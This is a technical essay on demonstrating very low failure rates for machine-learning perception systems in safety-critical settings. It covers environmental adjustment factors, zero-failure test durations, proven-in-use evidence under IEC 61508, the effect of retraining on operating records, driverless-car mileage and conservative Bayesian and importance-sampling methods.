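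Some signs of trouble can be detected without labels or model confidence. In Kopanitsa's hospitals, missing and late data signalled trouble before confirmed outcomes arrived. But such signs do not reliably measure error. In *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026), a model that predicted which mobile customers would leave met its targets for up to about five months. Its precision had already fallen sharply by then, and the standard indicators of changed or missing data did not explain the fall.

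### How hardware engineers adjust a rate

Hardware engineers routinely move failure rates between environments. They take a component's rate under reference conditions from a handbook and multiply it by factors for stresses such as temperature or vibration. For temperature, they commonly use the Arrhenius equation:

factor = e^((E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂))

T₁ and T₂ are the old and new temperatures in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is the activation energy, which determines how strongly heat speeds up the process that wears the part out. With an assumed E of 0.5 electronvolts, raising the temperature from 40 to 60 °C triples the rate. The robot's computer, which has 500 FIT of dangerous failures at 40 °C, would have about 1,500 FIT at 60 °C.

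In *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure*, published in *Reliability: Theory & Applications*, Schäbe (2025) asks whether engineers may use failure statistics outside the situation in which they were collected. He observes that engineers often adapt the data by "simple engineering judgment". He describes two dangers, both for hardware only. The first is a heavier load, which changes the failure probability, though an adjustment factor can in principle account for this. The second is a single overwhelming influence, which makes the old probability irrelevant. For example, if high voltage from a railway's traction supply reaches a device that cannot withstand it, the device fails at once, whatever its failure rate was in the laboratory.

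For a learned model, a new mix of known conditions resembles the heavier load. An untested condition may resemble the high voltage if the model always fails in it. The comparison is not exact, because failures caused by welding flashes that occur at random still have a rate, as Schäbe accepts for design faults with random triggers. But if the buyer mounts the camera where a pillar permanently hides one entrance, no factor can adjust the old rate to fit the new site.

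Schäbe also points out that engineers work to keep the old statistics valid. They run new parts before use to weed out early failures, replace parts before they wear out, and follow standards on temperature and electrical interference. The robot's owner could do something similar by installing fixed lamps, screening off the welding bay and issuing the same overalls as in the test factory. Making the new factory resemble the test factory may be easier than predicting what the model will do under different conditions.

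### Whether a learned model could have adjustment factors

A handbook factor works because heat affects every part of a given type through much the same physical process. A fog factor would likewise have to work for any detector. Li and colleagues tested this with three detectors whose weights were fixed and 7,481 road images, edited to add controlled amounts of fog, darkness, rain and snow. The vehicles in each image stayed the same, so only the weather and light could change the result. They required an F1 score of at least 0.65.

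| Detector | F1 in clear conditions | F1 in medium fog and strong darkness | Settings that meet the requirement, of 4,201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 0.643 | 3,007 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 0.663 | 2,266 |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 0.667 | 489 |

The detector that scored best in clear conditions was the only one to fail in this mixture of fog and darkness, though it passed in the most settings overall. Multiplying every detector's clear-condition score by the same factor could not produce the scores in fog and darkness, because it would leave the ranking unchanged.

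Li and colleagues also tested using one detector's measurements to make pass-or-fail decisions about another. These decisions were wrong 34.5 percent of the time, compared with 0.95 percent when they were based on the detector's own measurements. When the researchers combined measurements from all three detectors and corrected for each one's general level, which is close to what a handbook factor would do, 12.3 percent of the decisions were still wrong, or 5.2 percent with three times as many measurements.

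A table of adjustments is more likely to work if it is made for a single detector. The detector's performance changed smoothly enough with the weather that a few tests could predict the results of many others. With at most 64 tested settings for each combination of factors, the method got only 23 of 9,120 predictions wrong. Developers could therefore supply a table with each version of a model, covering conditions that an instrument can measure.

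Such a table is less reliable in a new place. Li and colleagues predicted how weather would affect a detector in a new road scene. Their predictions were right for 78 percent of settings with no tests in that scene, and for 82 percent after four. The reference scenes came from the same drive, so another city would probably be harder. Edited photographs may also leave out effects such as water on the lens. An F1 of 0.65 is also far from a safety target. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, developers could not measure the adjustments directly, because they would see almost no failures in any setting.

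### What would settle the question

The five views depend on different facts about the new environment.

| View | What has to be true | Test that would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| The model gets a share of the failure budget | Nearly all demands come from tested conditions, in known proportions | Predict the new site's rate by reweighting, then measure it |
| Errors are design faults | The monitor still catches the model's errors | Collect model errors at the new site and count those the monitor misses |
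| Reliability belongs to a described use | Each kind of demand has the same failure probability at every site | Compare the same kind of demand across sites |
| The estimate follows current conditions | The listed conditions include whatever makes the model fail | Leave out one site or season, then check the estimates for it |
| Harm in the field decides | Local traffic and roads do not change the result much | Compare the record city by city |

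The case for using a monitor depends least on how well the model performs. But the monitor's performance also depends on its environment, and dust that never affected a laser scanner in the old factory may blind it in the new one.

When an operator that judges its cars by harm in the field enters a new city, it has only its record from other places to judge them by. Waymo's results compared with those of human drivers varied widely from city to city.

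The most informative experiment is to predict the number of misses at the new factory and then count them. The developers freeze the model, measure its failure rate in each condition at the old factory, and weight those rates by how often each condition occurs at the new one. Then they label a random sample from the new factory. If they expected 20 misses in 10,000 approaches and find 24, reweighting has worked. If they find 40, the factories differ in some way that the list of conditions does not capture. Extra misses during welding flashes point to an untested condition, while extra misses in ordinary night lighting suggest that "night" covers different things in the two factories.

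One successful prediction supports the method for one factory. A manufacturer who wants to sell the camera to any factory within the stated domain has to repeat the experiment at randomly selected sites, and the number of sites matters more than the number of images. Five successes in five factories would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the prediction fails in fewer than 45 percent of such factories. The manufacturer would need 29 successes in 29 factories to show that it fails in fewer than 10 percent.

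## How much evidence a very low failure rate requires

The figure is 29 factories because, if the prediction failed in one factory in ten, the chance of 29 successes in a row would be 0.9²⁹, or just under 5 percent. The same reasoning shows how long a system must run without a dangerous failure before anyone can claim a low failure rate.

### The zero-failure calculation

If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of getting through T hours without one is e^(−λT). The tester chooses T so that a system exactly at the limit would have only a small chance, 1 − C, of passing, where C is the confidence level. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 1 − C gives:

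T = −ln(1 − C) / λ

At 95 percent confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the test time is 3 divided by the rate. For the robot buyer's limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, that is 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years for one robot. At 99 percent confidence, it is 46 million hours. According to Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 requires only 70 percent confidence, which would reduce the time to 12 million hours.

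Such a test also rejects most systems that meet the limit. A robot whose true failure rate is half the limit would run 30 million hours without a failure only 22 percent of the time. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, it needs a true rate of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is 28 times better than the buyer requires. The tester can allow one failure by extending the test to 47 million hours, or two by extending it to 63 million. But Analog Devices notes that some engineers accept no systematic failures, and would fix the cause and restart the count.

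### What a fleet adds

A thousand robots running day and night accumulate 30 million hours in 3.4 years, and ten thousand do so in about four months. Annex D of IEC 61508-7, the part of the standard that describes techniques, allows a developer to add up hours from several sites if the software version is identical at every site, the operational profile is similar, and there is an effective system for reporting failures (IEC, 2000).

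Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that running a million copies for an hour each is not equivalent to running one copy for a million hours. One of their examples is a program that cannot handle February 29. If it starts on March 1, 2016, it runs correctly for 35,040 hours and fails on the next leap day. A fleet of 1,000 robots with that fault would have recorded 35 million failure-free hours, enough to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, before all of them failed on the same day.

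A frozen, stateless image model has no calendar or counter, so this example applies mainly to the software around it. But testing can similarly miss conditions in the model's surroundings. A thousand robots running continuously from April to September collect 4.4 million hours, none of them with low winter sun. Adding robots would increase the hours without covering winter, and robots in the same factory also operate under the same lighting and around the same people.

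### The 1993 arguments against testing alone

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed 10⁻⁹. At that limit, its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers would wait, on average, more than a million years to see a failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

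Developers had hoped to avoid such waits by fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with published data on six programs. In one, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, assuming ten inputs a second. But finding the last of those faults alone would take about 340,000 years of testing at normal speed.

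Redundant versions do not solve the problem either. Suppose two versions each fail at 10⁻⁵ per hour. If their failures are independent, they fail together at about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. But if the true joint rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, a thousand times higher, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can never establish independence at these levels, though they can refute it.

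In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined testing, extrapolation from past fixes, redundancy and good engineering practice. They found that even the combined evidence from these fell short of some real requirements, often by several orders of magnitude. They thought society could then do without the system, accept limited confidence in it, or set a less strict target. They wanted society to make this decision openly, as a judgment about acceptable risk, because the technical evidence could not settle it.

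### Replies since 1993

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stood by their main message but said they had never set a fixed limit on what testing can show. Other writers had credited them with one, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. What testers can show depends on the system and the evidence available. Faster computers had also made very long simulated tests feasible, but it was often unclear whether the test equipment and the method for judging the answers could be trusted.

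Faster computers can shorten testing for the robot. At 20 approaches an hour, 30 million hours contain 600 million approaches. If each recorded approach takes half a second to process, one computer needs 9.5 years and a hundred computers need five weeks. Butler and Finelli had noted that a system with few inputs per hour could be tested this way, but they thought the method was of little use for flight controls, which receive ten or more inputs a second and depend on earlier inputs. For the robot, the remaining obstacle is data, since someone has to record 600 million different approaches and establish the right answer for each.

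Others drew the opposite lesson from the 1993 papers. They argued that if nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, aviation is right to certify software without one. Daniels and Tudor go further and doubt that software has a meaningful failure rate at all. Littlewood and Strigini answer that disagreements about which development practices are best are disagreements about how often the resulting systems will fail, which is a question of probability. This seems right, although it does not make the probability easier to measure.

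### Proven in use

Functional safety standards let a developer rely on past operation instead of prescribed development methods, an approach called "proven in use". In IEC's annex, this approach is meant mainly for existing software such as operating systems, libraries and compilers. The table compares the failure-free hours that different sources require at 95 percent confidence for functions in frequent or continuous use.

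| Level | IEC | Ladkin and Littlewood | Braband and Schäbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 3 × 10⁶ | 3 × 10⁵ | 3 × 10⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 3 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10⁶ | not given |
| SIL 3 | 3 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁷ | not given |
| SIL 4 | 3 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ |

IEC divides three by the lower end of each SIL band, while Ladkin and Littlewood divide it by the upper end. Both columns rise by a factor of 1,000 from SIL 1 to SIL 4 because the permitted rates fall by the same factor. Braband and Schäbe's figures for SIL 1 and SIL 4 differ by a factor of only 100. The first matches IEC's and the second matches Ladkin and Littlewood's, so Braband and Schäbe appear to have mixed the two conventions. A developer who used their SIL 4 figure would have a tenth of the hours in IEC's table.

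The upper end of a band is enough to show that a system falls within it. Analog Devices suggests that the lower end may leave room for the other parts of the safety function, since a component that uses a tenth of the budget needs a failure rate ten times lower. The choice can determine whether the evidence is sufficient. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who has about 10⁸ failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use it at SIL 3. That is three times the hours required by the pair's table, but a third of those required by IEC's.

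They would reject the client's claim anyway, because the client could hardly show that the new operational profile is identical to the old one. IEC requires only a "similar" profile for combining sites, but its conditions for the calculation require equal test and operating distributions.

The recorded hours and failure counts may also be wrong. Analog Devices warns that shipped units may sit in storage and that users often tolerate glitches without reporting them. If a vendor has sold 1,000 robots, but 200 are in storage and the rest run 16 hours a day, the fleet accumulates 4.7 million hours a year. Assuming that all 1,000 run continuously would give 8.8 million.

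Unreported failures weaken the claim more. If only a share d of dangerous failures is recorded, T hours with no recorded failures support a rate of 3/(d × T) per hour. With 30 million hours and half of the failures recorded, the rate is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the people the camera misses usually walk past unharmed, and only one miss in a hundred is recorded, the same hours support a rate of only 10⁻⁵ per hour, the upper limit of SIL 1.

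IEC's annex also describes a calculation that needs no failure rate. If a program has 4,000 separate properties and each of 75,000 runs tests one at random, the chance that at least one property remains untested is about 3 in 100,000. A learned model has no comparable list of properties to test, because a correct answer on one image does not guarantee a correct answer on a slightly different one.

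### What retraining does to the count

Morikawa and Matsubara point out that a proven-in-use argument requires an identical program file and the same processor, with an operating record of perhaps a year or more. They conclude that a developer who relies on this argument cannot retrain the model. Any changed software is a new item, as the chapter *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* says, so a retrained model's operating record starts at zero.

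Frequent retraining therefore limits how low a failure rate a fleet can demonstrate. The table gives the lowest rate that a version's own record can support on its last day in service, assuming 1,000 robots running day and night.

| Time between versions | Hours per version | Rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 years | 30 million | 10⁻⁷ |
| 6 months | 4.4 million | 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
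| 1 month | 730,000 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

If the developer released a new version every month, the fleet could never support a claim above SIL 1 in this way, even if no robot failed. To reach 10⁻⁷ within six months, the owner would need about 6,800 robots, and by then the developer would be withdrawing the version that the claim described.

Even if retraining removes known errors, hours logged before it may count as evidence for the new version only if there is reason to believe that this version is no worse. Daniels and Tudor likewise allow earlier data to count if the developer can justify why the change does not invalidate them. They add that 10,000 hours with ten failures, all since fixed, are much weaker evidence than 10,000 hours with none, because further faults probably remain.

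### The mileage calculation for driverless cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND, applies the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. American traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars had no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating their death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

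These distances seemed out of reach for test fleets at the time. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, and at that year's pace they would have passed 275 million in July. But reaching that distance is not enough by itself, because every death counts, including those caused by other drivers, and a single death raises the requirement to 435 million miles. Waymo's mileage also excludes rural roads and freeways, which the national death rate includes.

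Driverless taxis' large total mileage also combines many software versions, so each version still has little. At the early-2026 pace, a version in service for ten weeks would cover about 34 million miles. If no one died in those miles, the data would support only an upper bound of roughly nine deaths per 100 million miles, or about eight times the human rate.

### Starting from a limited prior belief

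Bayesian inference begins with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. A favourable prior can shorten the test, but few assessors can justify a complete probability distribution for an unknown rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, they need to supply only one or two statements they can defend. The calculation then uses whichever prior consistent with those statements gives the least confidence in the system.

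Suppose an assessor believes, with probability θ, that the robot's rate is no higher than ε, and wants confidence C that it is no higher than p. In the worst case, a good system has a rate of exactly ε, and a bad one has a rate just above p, where it is hardest to detect. Comparing how well each explains T hours without a failure gives:

T = ln[(1 − θ)/θ × C/(1 − C)] / (p − ε)

The next table uses an ε of 10⁻⁸, a p of 10⁻⁷ and 95 percent confidence.

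| Prior belief that the rate is at most 10⁻⁸ | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33 million |
| 80% | 17 million |
| 90% | 8.3 million |

With a prior belief of 90 percent, the fleet of 1,000 robots would finish in less than a year instead of 3.4 years. With a prior of 50 percent, the method needs slightly more time than the ordinary calculation. Most of the saving therefore comes from the prior, because an assessor who starts 90 percent sure of the 10⁻⁸ failure rate only has to reduce the doubt from 10 to 5 percent.

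For conventional software, the prior can come from the quality of development. Ladkin and Littlewood cite work by Strigini and Povyakalo that combines operating history with evidence that a program has no faults. Nobody can plausibly claim that a model trained to recognise people has no faults, so the better source of a prior is a measured record of an earlier version, or of the same version in use elsewhere.

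Suppose an earlier version ran for 300 million hours without a failure, which supports a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁸ per hour at 95 percent confidence, and engineers are 90 percent sure that the retrained version is no worse. If the assessor treats both figures as degrees of belief, the doubts of 5 and 10 percent add up to at most 15 percent, which leaves a prior probability of at least 85 percent that the new version's rate is within 10⁻⁸. The new version then needs 13 million failure-free hours instead of 30 million. Comparing both versions on the same recordings could support the 90 percent figure, provided that the recordings include cases the new version might handle worse.

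The method can also adapt a prior from one site for use at another. If no condition becomes more than four times as common at the new site, a believed failure rate of 10⁻⁸ becomes 4 × 10⁻⁸. With a prior of 90 percent, the robots then need 12 million failure-free hours at the new site instead of 8.3 million. If some condition could become ten times as common, the old record supports a rate of only 10⁻⁷, which equals the target. In the worst case, no amount of failure-free operation would then raise the assessor's confidence above 90 percent.

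Conservative Bayesian inference assumes that the new operating hours match the site's real operational profile and that the failure rate stays constant. A single failure can also reduce confidence to zero, because the worst-case prior can place all the systems that meet the target at a failure rate of exactly zero, which the failure rules out. To avoid this, the assessor has to state in advance the lowest failure rate the system could plausibly have, which is easier for a learned model than for a simple valve controller.

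### Testing the dangerous cases more often

Testers can also save time by concentrating on demands that are likely to cause a failure, such as the approaches staged behind a pallet, and weighting the results to match the operational profile. Zhao calls this method importance sampling. Each failure on an input x counts P(x)/Q(x) times, where P(x) is how often x occurs in the operational profile and Q(x) is how often it occurs in the test.

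Demonstrating that the robot meets its limit of 5 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per approach takes 600 million ordinary approaches. Suppose that people are partly hidden in one approach in 10,000, and that the model fails only in those cases. The robot then meets the limit if the model misses no more than one hidden person in 20,000. Testers can demonstrate this by staging 60,000 approaches with partly hidden people, provided the model misses none of them.

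That saving depends entirely on the claim that the model never fails elsewhere. Suppose the testers add 60,000 ordinary approaches to check this claim. One miss among these would count about twice, because ordinary approaches make up nearly all of real use but only half of the test. The estimated failure probability would then be 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, more than 3,000 times the limit. Even with no misses, 60,000 ordinary approaches would support a bound no lower than 5 × 10⁻⁵. Importance sampling therefore cannot replace evidence about ordinary cases, which has to come from a much larger set of recordings or from an independent monitor.

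The weights also depend on the environment. If people at another factory are partly hidden in 1 of every 1,000 approaches, the same tests support a claim of only 5 × 10⁻⁸ failures per approach, or 10⁻⁶ per hour at 20 approaches an hour. The developers can correct for this without repeating the tests, as long as partly hidden people look much the same in both factories. If the new factory hides people behind wire mesh instead of pallets, the developers have to stage new cases.

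Recordings of the staged approaches are especially useful after retraining, because one computer can run a new version of the model on all 60,000 in a little over eight hours, at half a second each. However, once developers have used the misses to improve the model, a run with no misses on the same recordings no longer supports the failure rate, and they need 60,000 new recordings.
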